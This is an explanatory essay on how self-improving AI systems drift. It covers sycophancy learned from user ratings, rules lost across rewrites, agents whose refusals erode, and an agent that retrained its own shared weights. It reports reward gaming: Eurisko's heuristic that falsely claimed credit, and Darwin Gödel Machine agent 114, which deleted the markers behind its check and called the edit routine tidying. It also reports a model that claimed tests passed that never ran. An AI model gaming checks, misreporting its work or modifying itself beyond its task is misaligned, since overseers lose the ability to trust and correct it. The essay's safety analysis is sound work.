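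Neither of Composer's two live cases shows users stopping the gaming, though. When Cursor discarded the broken calls, it also discarded users' reactions to them, and it found the excess questions through its own monitoring. Jackson and colleagues also say their argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, and a reward that did so would leave little to game.

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which can be too soon for anyone to notice a flaw. A programmer may keep an edit with a hidden security flaw for months, and it would count as a success from the start.

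The claim is most plausible where users can check a result quickly and care more about the result than about how the conversation feels. Users of chat assistants often meet neither condition. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as confirming a fantasy of persecution or scripting every message in a romance. The most common severe form occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, which a rating given on the spot can't reflect. However, users chose which conversations to rate, and the study mostly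 measured potential rather than actual harm.

Experiments give a more mixed picture. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic assistant (one that flatters and agrees), a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic assistant; about a third would have done so by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

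Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with it. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the ordinary model was right 59.6 percent of the time, a version instructed to put accuracy first 81.9 percent, and a strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary model, which was already fairly agreeable. A loop that rewarded satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the accurate version, though these results don't suggest that it would keep increasing flattery. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

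Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so the other 98 percent would have had nothing to report. The experiment shows that unforgiving users protect others only if they see the same behavior. Because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how quickly real ones would notice.

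### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users in its own test had liked. It began releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

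According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations may also have increased sycophancy in some cases.

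Changes that are harmless separately can together teach a model to flatter. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the frank reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering reply 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds one third. Suppose also that w starts at 0.1 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.15. Either change alone brings w to 0.25, where the frank reply still scores higher, but both together bring it to 0.4, and the model learns to flatter.

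Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's tests with fixed sets of prompts, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it largely measured the approval that the model had been partly trained to win. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

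Users' reactions did help expose the problem. Within two days of the release, early usage and feedback had made it clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. This partly supports Cursor's argument, but the correction came only after the update had reached everyone. It also depended on people interpreting the feedback, because the summary numbers had looked good. An automatic gate using the same numbers would also have accepted the update, without any input from the testers who had doubts.

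OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B results look good. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would account for regret that users feel only later, but a longer measurement period also gives the model more time to change the users whose satisfaction is being measured.

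### When a model changes the data it learns from

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. If the bank retrains its model on these outcomes, the data will partly reflect the model's earlier predictions.

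Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or error, of the model on a piece of data z. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk as

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest possible PR. Ordinary retraining does something simpler. It takes the data that the current model θ(t) produced and chooses

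θ(t+1) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ(t)).

This treats the data as fixed, although deploying θ(t+1) will change it. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

A simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose a code editor predicts the chance that a programmer will choose library A for a new project, and displays the prediction. The prediction is 0.5 + θ, where θ is the only variable. A higher prediction persuades more programmers to choose A, so the share who choose it is 0.7 + 0.25θ. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the programmer chooses A and 0 otherwise.

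Retraining sets the next prediction equal to the share just observed. Starting from 0, θ moves to 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and approaches 0.267. The model is stable at that value because the prediction and the actual share are both 76.7 percent. But the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.4.

| Model | θ | Prediction | Actual share | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
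| After one round of retraining | 0.200 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.400 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model is overconfident, since it predicts 90 percent when only 80 percent choose A. It still has the lowest loss because its stronger influence makes programmers' choices more alike and therefore easier to predict. Retraining never produces this model because it doesn't account for that influence. The loss also doesn't depend on whether library A is any good. If the goal is for programmers to choose the library that suits their project, the "optimal" model may serve it worse than the stable one.

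Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles under three conditions. The loss must be *β-jointly smooth*, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. It must be *γ-strongly convex*, so that it curves upward at least as steeply as a bowl of curvature γ and has a single lowest point. And the data must be *ε-sensitive*, so that moving the parameters by some distance moves the distribution of data by at most ε times that distance. (They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.)

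Retraining from two different starting models then multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If

ε < γ/β,

this factor is below one, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. In the library example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.25, so the distance to the stable point shrinks to a quarter in each round. Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If a model has little influence on its users, then, the stable model is close to the optimal one.

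When a system's predictions strongly influence the outcome, retraining can fail to settle. For example, suppose a navigation app predicts the chance that a road will be jammed. If the prediction is 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise they all take it and it jams. Retrained each day on the previous day's traffic, the app alternates between predicting a 100% and a 0% chance of a jam. No stable point exists, and the best the app can do is predict 50% every day.

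The theorem does not cover a model like Composer, because a large neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may still converge, but there is no guarantee, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a network's predictions and not directly on its weights, which brings the theory closer to practice because users respond only to what the model does.

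Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. This may fail too, because people form habits. A programmer who has used an assistant for a year may write vaguer requests than before. If Cursor then brought back last year's model, that programmer might send it different data than they did the first time.

Deciding how often to release is also difficult. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) studies a learner that must choose, after each new piece of data, whether to deploy an updated model or keep collecting. Deploying too often can shift the data enough to hamper convergence, but a learner that never deploys cannot reach a stable point. Cursor releases versions quickly so that its data matches the current model, but this leaves users little time to adjust to each one.

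A retraining loop may stabilize even though the system no longer serves its original purpose. For example, if people grow used to a flattering assistant and rate frank replies badly, retraining on their ratings will keep it flattering.

### Improvements that reverse after release

A system that rewrites itself must repeatedly decide whether to replace its current version with a candidate. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study how often a candidate that looks better in a test is worse once deployed. They use the term *improvement fidelity* for how well test gains match real gains in direction and order, across the updates the system actually proposes.

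In the notation used earlier, a test reports the gain M(c) − M(v) when candidate c competes with incumbent v. Let W(v) be the world that results from deploying v, including how other people and systems respond to it. The real gain is

J(c, W(c)) − J(v, W(v)).

A test that holds everyone else's behavior fixed can at best measure J(c, W(v)) − J(v, W(v)). It misses J(c, W(c)) − J(c, W(v)), which is how much the candidate gains or loses from its own effect on the world.

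Wang and colleagues prove that if the test scores every version within ε of its real value, its estimate of any gain is within 2ε. The test therefore correctly identifies any real change larger than 2ε as a gain or a loss. Accuracy on average doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a test ranks 100 versions perfectly except that it swaps two neighbors. If the proposer keeps offering the worse of those two as a replacement for the better one, the test will approve the worse version every time. A proposer that searches for high scores may well concentrate on such mistakes.

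Wang and colleagues tested these ideas entirely in simulation. They examined 90 decisions, divided equally between two simplified forms of poker, Leduc and Kuhn, and Melting Pot, a collection of games for several agents. Each decision offered a fixed set of candidates and the option of keeping the incumbent. In 51 of the 90, none of the options the test ranked best was among the best after deployment.

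Another experiment with Leduc poker varied how far the opponents could adapt. When they had one step to respond, 2.5 percent of the updates that had looked like improvements made the player worse. With eight steps, 51.7 percent did. These rates don't carry over to a coding assistant, because poker opponents profit from a player's weaknesses and most users have no such motive. But the effect of time matters for A/B tests, because a short trial mostly captures people's first response. If the trial includes only a small share of users, the world around them also barely changes.

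Testing every candidate in a realistic setting would usually cost too much. Wang and colleagues' method, PIVOT-KG, uses past decisions to estimate how test gains differ from real ones, then runs a limited number of realistic trials on the candidates whose results are most likely to improve the final choice. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four realistic trials, PIVOT-KG had an average *regret* (the gap between the chosen option and the best one available) of 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when candidates for trial were picked at random.

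The benefit varied across experiments. With two trials, regret fell from 0.046 to 0.009 in Leduc poker but barely changed in Kuhn poker, and the main Melting Pot comparison was inconclusive. In an earlier driving experiment with only one trial, PIVOT-KG did worse than random selection. Choosing the right candidate to examine doesn't help much if the trial is too noisy to distinguish it from the others.

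Because they used a simulation, Wang and colleagues could also start the incumbent and the candidate from the same state and expose both to the same chance events. A company with a live service can't do this, because it can't return its users to the habits they had before an update. It could instead give the candidate to whole groups, such as all the programmers at certain firms, and wait for their behavior to adjust. A 30-day trial would span 144 of Cursor's five-hour cycles.

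## How rules are lost when a system edits its own instructions, memory or weights

A service that runs 144 cycles in a month may replace part of itself 144 times. Each new version starts from the instructions, memory or weights of the one before, so a rule stored there survives only if every rewrite keeps it. The library lost its permission rule when one candidate omitted it.

Suppose each rewrite has a 98 percent chance of keeping a given rule. The chance that the rule is still there after n rewrites is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 36 percent after 50 rewrites and 5 percent after 144. A file that started with 20 such rules would have about seven left after 50 rewrites, on average. For one rule to have a 95 percent chance of lasting 50 rewrites, each rewrite would have to keep it about 99.9 percent of the time.

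A gate helps only if the score depends on the rule. If each rewrite has a 2 percent chance of dropping the rule, and the gate rejects such a rewrite with probability d, the chance of losing the rule in one cycle is 0.02 × (1 − d). When d is 0.9, the rule has a 90 percent chance of lasting 50 cycles. When the score never depends on the rule, d is zero and the chance is 36 percent, the same as without a gate. For many rules, d is somewhere between zero and one. If a rule matters in one request out of 1,000 and the test contains 200 requests, there is only an 18 percent chance that the test includes a relevant case, and one failure in 200 may not change the gate's decision.

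Optimizing for a score can also lead a system to delete rules. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that edits prompts to raise a test score. When it added advice about competition mathematics to a prompt, training accuracy rose from 60 to 66.7 percent, but accuracy on separate validation problems fell slightly, from 51.1 to 50.2 percent. The agent recorded a permanent lesson that such additions hurt, and spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt. The 0.9-point drop was weak evidence for that lesson, since on a different task the same prompt scored 4.2 points lower when the agent repeated a validation test. Shorter instructions may well suit mathematics problems, but an optimizer that favors cutting has no reason to keep a rule that doesn't affect the score.

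### When a rewrite condenses everything

One bad rewrite can remove nearly everything at once, whereas the calculation above treats each rule as lost separately. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They studied an agent that keeps a file of strategies from past tasks and has a language model rewrite the whole file after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday applications such as email. At step 60 the file held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step the model condensed the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had scored with no file.

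This is a single case study, and a check that compared accuracy before and after the edit would probably have caught the loss. But accuracy fell because the missing text had helped with the benchmark tasks. If the file had also contained a rule against forwarding customers' addresses, and no task tested it, losing that rule would not have lowered accuracy any further. An agent can later relearn a useful strategy from new tasks, but those tasks would give it no evidence of the missing rule.

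Zhang and colleagues also describe a slower effect, brevity bias, in which repeated optimization makes prompts shorter and more generic. They cite earlier work on prompts for writing software tests, where optimization kept producing nearly identical instructions to check that the code behaves as expected. These instructions left out the details that a particular program needs.

Their remedy is to store the file as separate items. A language model proposes small additions or corrections, and ordinary code merges them into the file. An item then stays unless something removes it, whereas a model that rewrites the whole file loses any item it doesn't copy. The method improved results by an average of 10.6 percent on agent tasks and 8.6 percent on financial ones, compared with other ways of adapting prompts and memory.

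Those gains are in task performance, and an itemized file can still lose a rule. Each item records how often the agent found it helpful or harmful, and a cleanup step removes items that look redundant. The agent would rarely mark a rule for a rare emergency as helpful, and it might even mark a rule as harmful for preventing it from finishing a task. The cleanup step could also mistake two similarly worded rules for duplicates when they cover different cases.

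### A classifier that detected no cases

A system may lose the right behavior even when its score counts that behavior, if the test contains too few relevant cases. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied a system at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, that rewrites its own prompt for finding symptoms in doctors' notes. They used the language model Llama 3.1 70B and 400 clinician-labeled notes, half for developing the prompt and half for validation. The prompt began as just the symptom's name, and the system ran for seven iterations.

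The rarest symptom was Long COVID brain fog, which appeared in 3 percent of the notes, or about six of the 200 used for validation. The system's sensitivity, the share of true cases it found, swung between 100 percent and zero. In the third and sixth iterations it found no cases, yet its accuracy was 95 to 97 percent, because "no" was the correct answer for 97 percent of the notes.

The system lost an ability that its own score measured. It worked toward set levels of sensitivity and specificity (the share of notes without the symptom that it correctly left alone). It also compared prompts by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct, and returned to the previous prompt if F1 fell on the development notes. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group's own summary, emphasizes that accuracy hides such a failure,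 but this system did not optimize for accuracy.

Part of the explanation is that each iteration dealt with one kind of error. When there were too many false alarms, a language model explained each one, and another step used these explanations to add exclusions to the prompt. That step did not receive a list of the cases the current prompt already got right, so it had little information to show that an exclusion would also rule out real patients. The next iteration tried to recover the missed cases and produced too many false alarms again. With about six cases, a single note changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell a good correction from a lucky one.

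Cagan and colleagues first added an agent that watched the results and redirected the system when it stopped improving. On brain fog, this produced the best F1 on the development notes, 0.47, but scored zero on the validation notes. They then tried letting all seven iterations finish and picking the one with the best development score. For brain fog, the chosen iteration had a validation F1 of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the last iteration. But this method picked the first iteration for all three symptoms in the study, so it protected the classifier by discarding every later rewrite. The second iteration would have scored higher on brain fog, at 0.44.

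Rarity explains only part of the decline. Between the first and last iterations, F1 fell by 17 percent for chest pain, which appeared in 12 percent of notes, but by 45 percent for shortness of breath, which appeared in 23 percent.

### Experience, tools and workflow

A rule can also stop working while its text or training remains in place, because the system has added something that outweighs it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that improved themselves in four ways: accumulating memories, making tools, reorganizing their workflow and retraining their weights. The table gives results from experiments in which the researchers also tried a simple remedy.

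| What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused harmful code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of customer feedback | Average of several models | Acted against users' or others' interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Refused harmful code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
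| Weights | Absolute-Zero 7B | Gave safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

In the first experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarizing what had worked. Shao and colleagues then gave it harmful requests with those summaries in its context. Its weights had not changed, but it refused far less often, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. With the summaries in its context, it neither refused nor succeeded in a quarter of cases. The researchers tried to fix this by adding a sentence that told the agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision. This restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals, which suggests that the memories still affected the agent when it was told to decide independently.

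The customer-feedback experiment used 40 situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each paired a history in which an action had earned good feedback with a new request for which that action was wrong. In one, a user had been shot, and a medical agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing. Shao and colleagues wrote these histories themselves, so the 71.8 percent indicates how strongly a misleading history can influence an agent but is little evidence of how often such histories arise in practice.

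They also ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, letting its history develop. Its behavior was stable until sometime between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had become much less safe because it had linked refunds with good ratings. A model with a constant chance of losing a rule at each rewrite fits this poorly, since one rewarded mistake caused most of the decline in safety.

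The workflow experiment started with an agent that answered each coding request in a single step. An optimizer spent 20 iterations improving the agent's score on a standard set of programming problems, and produced a workflow that made three separate attempts and then chose among them. The choosing step tended to select detailed answers, and a working harmful program is more detailed than a refusal. If each attempt had a 36.3 percent chance of refusal, and the workflow refused only when all three did, the overall rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8 percent. The measured rate was 5.6 percent. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the close match may be partly a coincidence, but the calculation illustrates how a new workflow can remove most refusals without making the model itself any less likely to refuse.

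The tool experiments are weaker evidence of a lost rule, because they include no "before" measurement. In 25 test cases, an agent first did a harmless task, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive, and then a similar one with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5 percent of cases. In a little over half of these, the tool itself was unsafe, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Shao and colleagues did not test agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it is unclear how much of the risk came from reuse.

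In another test, Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into popular software projects, then had agents examine the projects and decide whether to turn them into tools. The best of six models, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.28 percent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69 percent of the time. Many of its refusals therefore depended on a short instruction that a later rewrite could drop.

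### Retraining the weights

Shao and colleagues also found that models became less safe when they trained on tasks they had written themselves, even if the tasks contained nothing harmful. In the Absolute-Zero system, one model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. Every Absolute-Zero model the researchers tested did worse on safety tests after training. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent.

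Several of these were base models, which normally receive little or no training in refusing requests and so rarely refuse to begin with. The clearest loss was in an agent that operates a computer and trains on its own recent failures. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterward it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may be shallow and easily eroded, and that training for success on tasks may strengthen a model's tendency to put the goal ahead of other constraints.

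To remedy the loss of safety in the weights, they added a short round of safety training after the self-training. For the Absolute-Zero model in the table, this raised the share of safe responses by about three percentage points, but the share remained below its original level.

In these experiments the researchers chose systems designed to retrain themselves, but an agent may also change a model's weights without being asked. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) explores whether a model can edit weights directly, first by repairing a damaged copy of itself and then by changing its own weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an agent that retrained its own model during routine maintenance.

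Irregular, an AI security research company, set up a system that ran two copies of one model, both loaded from the same weights file. One copy powered an application that translated plain-language requests into a query language called kelp. The other powered a coding agent that maintained the application. Irregular had made up kelp, so it is unsurprising that the application initially got none of the test queries right.

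The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent traced the problem to the shared model, trained it further and replaced the old weights with the new ones. This changed both the application and every future copy of the agent.

In the same experiments, an update of this kind removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. Another caused the model to memorize sensitive information, which it could later reproduce without access to the source. A test of kelp translations would have revealed neither change. Every service and agent that used the model received the new weights, so the effects also reached services unrelated to kelp. A reviewer who checked only the application's code might have found nothing wrong.

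Irregular gave the agent everything it needed for such an update, including the weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result. The experiments therefore show that the behavior is possible, but are weaker evidence of how common it is. Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix within the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole process.

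### Measuring drift from the first version

Operators who cannot inspect every rewrite could instead measure how far the system's behavior has moved. *SAHOO* does this with a Goal Drift Index, which compares the current version's responses with those of the first version:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical.

The semantic part measures change in meaning. A language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings (1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions), the semantic distance is (1 − s)/2. The distributional part uses the earth mover's distance to compare the distribution of recent embeddings with that of the original ones. The structural part measures changes in format, such as length, number of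 lines and use of lists. The lexical part compares how often each word appears.

To choose the weights, the researchers ran 18 tasks for three cycles each and had experts label which responses had drifted substantially. They picked the weights that best matched the labels and set 0.44 as the level at which the process should stop.

They compared each version with the first because small, noisy changes from one cycle to the next can hide a long-term trend. Suppose every rewrite moves the system 0.03 further in the same direction. A check that allows a change of 0.05 from the previous version would pass every rewrite, but by the 15th the system would be 0.45 from where it started, past the limit. Comparing with the first version also gives more chances to notice a missing rule. If the tenth rewrite deletes a rule, versions 10 and 11 both lack it, so comparing them shows no difference. A comparison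 with the first version could still detect the loss at version 11 or version 50.

*SAHOO* tested the index on 189 problems with a small language model, Qwen3-8B, for up to 20 cycles per problem. The average score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 in answering questions truthfully. The average GDI was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three, below the limit. Each cycle used a new prompt to improve the model's answers and did not retrain the model, so the results may not carry over to changes in weights. *SAHOO* also did not run the same cycles without the safeguards, so it is impossible to tell how much drift they prevented. The paper gives two incompatible figures, 27.5 and 91.5 percent, for the share of problems on which the process settled within the cycle limit.

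### Is distance the same as drift?

A system that improves has to change, and the index counts improvements as distance too. If the first version of a program is wrong, the corrected one may differ from it in meaning, length and vocabulary. Conversely, a serious loss can involve very little change. Suppose one new version of the library's assistant gives the same answers as before but in long bulleted lists, while another gives identical answers except that it occasionally reveals a restricted record. With some invented but plausible values, the index might look like this:

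| New version | Semantic | Distributional | Structural | Lexical | GDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers, new format | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Occasionally reveals a restricted record | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The harmless version scores over 20 times higher than the other, and neither version reaches the limit of 0.44. Fitting the weights to experts' judgments reduces this problem only if the experts saw similar cases. Three cycles of 18 tasks also provide little data to learn from.

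*SAHOO*'s results also show that a low average GDI does not ensure that a model is following the rules. On the truthfulness problems, the average GDI was 0.354, yet separate checks found 170 violations of explicit rules, more than half of them fabrications. The average was only slightly lower in programming and mathematics, where the checks found no violations. These averages can hide individual problems on which the GDI did rise.

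Using the first version as the reference also assumes that it behaved well. The researchers acknowledge that if the original was already misaligned, the index measures distance from the wrong behavior. The same problem arises if the desired behavior changes. For example, if a new privacy law requires the library to hide more records, a version that stays close to the original will break the law.

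A more direct approach is to define the goal and test for it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), the published version of the trading study described earlier, tested whether agents kept to a goal the researchers had explicitly given them. Shao and colleagues ran the same safety tests throughout training. For the library, this could mean asking every new version for a fixed set of restricted records and counting how many it reveals. The new format would not affect the result, and the test would catch the leak if the set included a record of the kind that leaks.

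Distance from the first version is less specific than such a test, but it can help people notice a change that nobody thought to test for. If the GDI jumps after a rewrite, a librarian could compare a sample of answers from the first and current versions and decide whether the difference is an improvement. To do this, the library needs to keep a working copy of the first version, along with the model and data it used.

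## Rewrites that change the metric itself

The library can test every version of its assistant on the same restricted records only if no version can alter the records, the test or the count of leaks. A system that edits its own code can often alter all three. Researchers first encountered this problem in the early 1980s.

### Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built Eurisko to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb for guiding a search. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program stored each concept or heuristic as a list of labeled slots. One slot held a score, from 0 to 1,000, for how useful the item had proved. In a war game, the score for energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that enough armor made ships immune to them. Another slot named the item's creator. The journalist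 George Johnson writes that these slots held Lenat's name at first, and that more of them named heuristics as the program produced its own concepts.

Eurisko stored heuristics the same way it stored everything else, so one heuristic could edit another. Lenat also stored the program's control procedure this way so that the program could improve it, but its attempts always caused bugs.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly rose almost to the maximum score. Lenat watched H59 run and found that it added its name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. An article on the forum LessWrong also describes a heuristic that entered itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, which made the program use it more often.

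Suppose ten heuristics each make one good discovery a night, and each discovery adds 10 points to the score of every heuristic listed as its discoverer. A heuristic listed only on its own discovery gains 10 points, while one that finds nothing but adds its name to all ten gains 100. The scores of the discoveries can still be accurate, because the false entry is in the record of who made them.

Eurisko could also have edited any safeguard that Lenat wrote into it, so he set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This was an early example of a protected layer.

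Eurisko also exploited rules that it could not change. It designed the winning fleets in a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules. In this game, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat didn't object, because the aim was to win the tournament, not to learn about real navies. Protected code stops a program from taking credit for others' discoveries, but the program can still exploit loopholes in the rules that the code enforces.

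### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The same weakness appeared four decades later in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-editing coding agent that Zhang and colleagues built. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it uses a test instead of a proof.

The system starts with one agent, built around a language model whose weights stay fixed, and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked and those that already have many offspring are less likely, but every agent has some chance. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to create a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

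The archive mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected them. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 percent. Much of this improvement seems real, because the best agent also solved 28.9 percent of the tasks in a different benchmark, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent.

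In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model the agents ran on. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one session, its output listed six tests as passed when it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations. If it avoided them completely, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the tasks, from 0 to 2.

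Over 150 rounds, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67, or 5 of the 6 available points, without gaming the check. Its lineage first improved the record of tool use, then tried various remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call from the text if no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It did so by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check detected no imitations, but the underlying fault remained.

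A comment in agent 114's code describes the edit as a switch from text markers to a structured format. A reviewer could easily take this for routine tidying. A selection rule based on the score would rank agent 114 above agent 96, although only agent 96 had made progress on the fault.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions while the agents edited themselves. They found more frequent gaming without this precaution but give no rates. Hiding the functions could not stop agent 114 because the check relied on markers that the agent's own code had to write.

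### What the protected layer has to include

The protected layer therefore has to include the scoring code, the raw observations that the code uses, the test data, the records of past scores and the gate. Designers can look for gaps by checking whether the system can make any edit that raises its score without changing its behavior. Agent 114's edit, H59's false signatures and the library tuner's change to start its clock later all did this.

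In the tool experiment, the sandbox (the isolated environment where the tools run) could have kept its own list of the commands it executed. A program outside the agent could then have compared this list with the model's text. Removing a line from the agent's code would have left both the list and the text intact.

A system with a protected layer cannot correct a mistake in its evaluator, or improve a slow test or a poor method of choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the selection of parents out of the agents' reach mainly because searching over these as well would have required far more computing. They suggest making both editable in future work, but they also suggest exploring a part that the system can never modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

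Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, separate two problems that need different remedies. An evaluator can drift, meaning its criteria for judging updates change, or it can stay fixed but favor the wrong updates because it was biased from the start. Protecting the evaluator prevents the system from causing drift, but it also makes any existing bias permanent.

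### Would an agent want to keep its goal?

A protected layer might be unnecessary if a capable system had its own reasons to leave its goal alone. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that such a system would have them. An agent whose goal is to win at chess is more likely to win if its future versions have the same goal, so it has a reason not to replace that goal with an easier one.

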